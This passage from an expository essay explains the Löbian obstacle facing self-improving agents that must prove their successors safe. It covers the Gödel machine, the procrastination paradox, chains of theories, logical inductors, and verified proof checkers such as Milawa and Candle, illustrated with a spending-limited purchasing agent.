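The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments no rewrite can be proved useful, and that a real machine can't use improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. The initial search is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous because the search divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs smaller shares. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possible ones, its share is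 1 in 10^20.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more basic problem for agents that build successors of the same design. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares explain it with an agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default.

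Suppose version A of the purchasing agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Version B follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Before A can install B, it needs a proof in T that whatever B does will be safe. The proof would go like this:

1. B's code shows that if B takes an action a, then T proves that a is safe.
2. If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. Therefore, if B takes an action a, then a is safe.

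T can prove step 1 by analysing the code. Step 2 looks harmless, but T usually can't prove it, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any theory T that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms a machine can recognise, and for any statement φ:

```
if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ",
then T proves φ
```

T can therefore prove step 2 for an action only if it proves that the action is safe. But A needs step 2 for every action it can't rule out in advance, which may include emptying the bank account. If T proved step 2 for that action, it would also prove that emptying the account is safe, and A's own safety check would be worthless.

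Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but doesn't prove φ.

1. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom and call the result U. U is consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, T would prove φ.
2. U proves that φ is false, and also that φ would be true if T proved it. So U proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. The argument in step 1 is simple enough to carry out in U. So U proves that U is consistent.
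4. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. This contradicts step 1, so T must prove φ after all.

A could avoid the problem by predicting each of B's actions and proving it safe, but then A would have to do all of B's work. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its chess moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they knew from its code that it would try to win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares worked, calls such abstract reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. In *New report* (2015), MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but considers such proofs the best available model of this kind of reasoning.

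The obstacle probably affects the Gödel machine too, since Fallenstein and Soares consider it very similar to their agent. A faster proof search helps only if the rewrites it finds are real improvements, and the machine can't generally prove that whatever its own theory proves is true. So it may not be able to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its proof search as easily as Schmidhuber suggests.

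Even an agent that leaves its code unchanged has this problem, because its future self is also a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, notes that most such agents with a strict safety rule would choose to destroy themselves, because they can't prove they will be safe later.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom to T that whatever T proves is true would not fix this. T would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

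Fallenstein and Soares use an example about pressing a button to show why such an axiom is dangerous. The same problem can arise with an invoice that the agent must pay but can pay on any date. If the agent waits today, tomorrow it will either pay or have a proof that the invoice will be paid later. If everything it proves is true, the invoice gets paid in both cases, so it may as well wait. The same argument applies every day, so the agent never pays.

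An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, so it takes its default action and pays today. So the obstacle that prevents useful rewrites also prevents this mistake. A good solution has to allow the rewrites without allowing endless delay.

### Chains of theories

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that T0's theorems about whole numbers are true, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't use this argument again. An agent that starts with a higher theory can approve more rewrites, but even one that starts with the millionth theory will run out in under 12 days if it has to approve its future self once a second.

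The chain would never end if each theory could approve a stronger one. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of systems that also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. An agent could then prove that it will pay the invoice on day t, where t is one of these extra numbers, so the day never comes.

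Fallenstein and Soares report a better result for a limited class of statements, those of the form "at every time t, this condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for each t. There is an infinite series of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory proves that any such statement the next one proves is true.

| Statement about the purchasing agent | Does the result apply? |
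|---|---|
| at every step, `paid` is at most `limit` | yes |
| at every step, the agent has paid only suppliers on the original list | yes |
| at some step, the agent pays the invoice | no |

The result therefore covers many of the rules a receiver would want, but not a promise to finish a job eventually. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to agents that maximise reward, provided later rewards count for less and less. The total reward after a distant date is then at most a small known amount, so the agent can compare two plans using a statement about every date.

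Each successor still needs a different theory, so an agent of this kind would have to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code. The workshop summary also describes model polymorphism, a method that lets an agent approve exact copies of itself, but only for some of its goals.

Most of these agents can't even rely on their own notes. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes the result in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can conclude that T proves the result, but not that the result is true. The agent could save the whole proof and check it again, but this takes space and time.

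A similar problem arises if the agent sees an identical copy make a decision that the agent also faces. Copying the decision would save time, but the agent can't prove that the copy's proof was right. One commenter on the workshop summary argues that the agent shouldn't copy the decision anyway. If an agent that did so were told that it was about to take some action, it might conclude that the action was safe and take it, however harmful it was.

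### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent can expect 99% of its confident judgments to be right without assuming that all of them are. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

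Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it has almost the same paradox as the proof-based systems.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices.

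Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. This is plausible because of how the market works. If a reasoner kept selling shares for 50 cents that it would predictably value at 90 cents later, a trader could repeatedly buy them early and sell them back at a profit.

This gives a receiver less assurance than a proof would. The condition limits profits in the long run, so the agent could still make a mistake in any early decision, including whether to install a dangerous successor. A small program can check a proof but not whether an agent's 99% confidence is justified. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full paper, calls the method a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves.

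### What a receiver can prove from outside

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about T, but the receiver can use a stronger theory. Suppose the agent uses PA, and "safe" is a statement about whole numbers, such as a limit on spending. ZFC proves that all of PA's theorems about whole numbers are true. Suppose also that the agent installs a successor only if it contains an exact copy of the agent's code for checking actions and successors, and can't act or install anything without it. The receiver can then demand this proof in ZFC:

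1. The first version takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Every version installs only successors with the same checks.
3. By induction, every version acts only on PA proofs.
4. Whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true.
5. Therefore, every action of every version is safe.

This single proof covers any number of successors. No version has to prove that its own theory is sound, because it only compares the new code for the checks with the old. But the agent can never improve those checks.

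If the agent uses ZFC instead, the receiver needs an extra axiom, for instance that ZFC's theorems about whole numbers are true. This adds little to what the receiver has to believe, since anyone who lets an agent act on ZFC proofs already relies on those theorems.

The obstacle also doesn't arise if the receiver's property depends only on an action filter. For the corrected spending agent, the proof that `paid` stays within `limit` doesn't assume that T's theorems are true, because the filter compares the numbers itself. Version A can therefore prove that version B will respect the limit if B has the same filter. The obstacle returns if the filter accepts an action because somebody has proved it safe.

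*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working interpreter that changes its own rules under outside control. The programs it runs can propose changes, but it accepts a change only with a Lean proof that existing expressions keep their meaning. For example, it accepts a rule that makes `(2 3 4)` mean 2 × 3 × 4, because `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. It rejects a rule that doubles every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would become 6.

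Programs can change the conditions for accepting changes, but only by passing another check one level up. Amin's system relies on Lean's kernel to check proofs independently, so it never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

### Provers that verify provers

An agent may also need a faster proof checker. The series of eleven checkers in *A self-verifying theorem prover*, known as Milawa, shows how an agent could switch to one without having to trust it first. The main theorem relates the most capable checker, Level 11, to the simplest, Level 1:

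```
if Level 11 accepts a proof of φ,
then a Level 1 proof of φ exists
```

The theorem compares two checkers and doesn't claim that φ is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving the theorem. Level 11 helped to find the necessary proofs before anyone had a reason to trust it. Software then translated them so that each level, starting with Level 1, could check the proof about the next level. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11.

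The receiver could therefore let the agent replace its proof checker, as long as PA proves that the new checker accepts only theorems of PA. Since PA proves only truths about whole numbers, the new checker does accept only theorems of PA, and the receiver's ZFC proof still works. The agent can make its checker faster any number of times, but it can't move to a stronger theory.

Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, also has a theorem about truth. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 uses essentially the same logic, so by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that this logic is consistent. The developers therefore had to assume that there are enough sets to interpret the logic.
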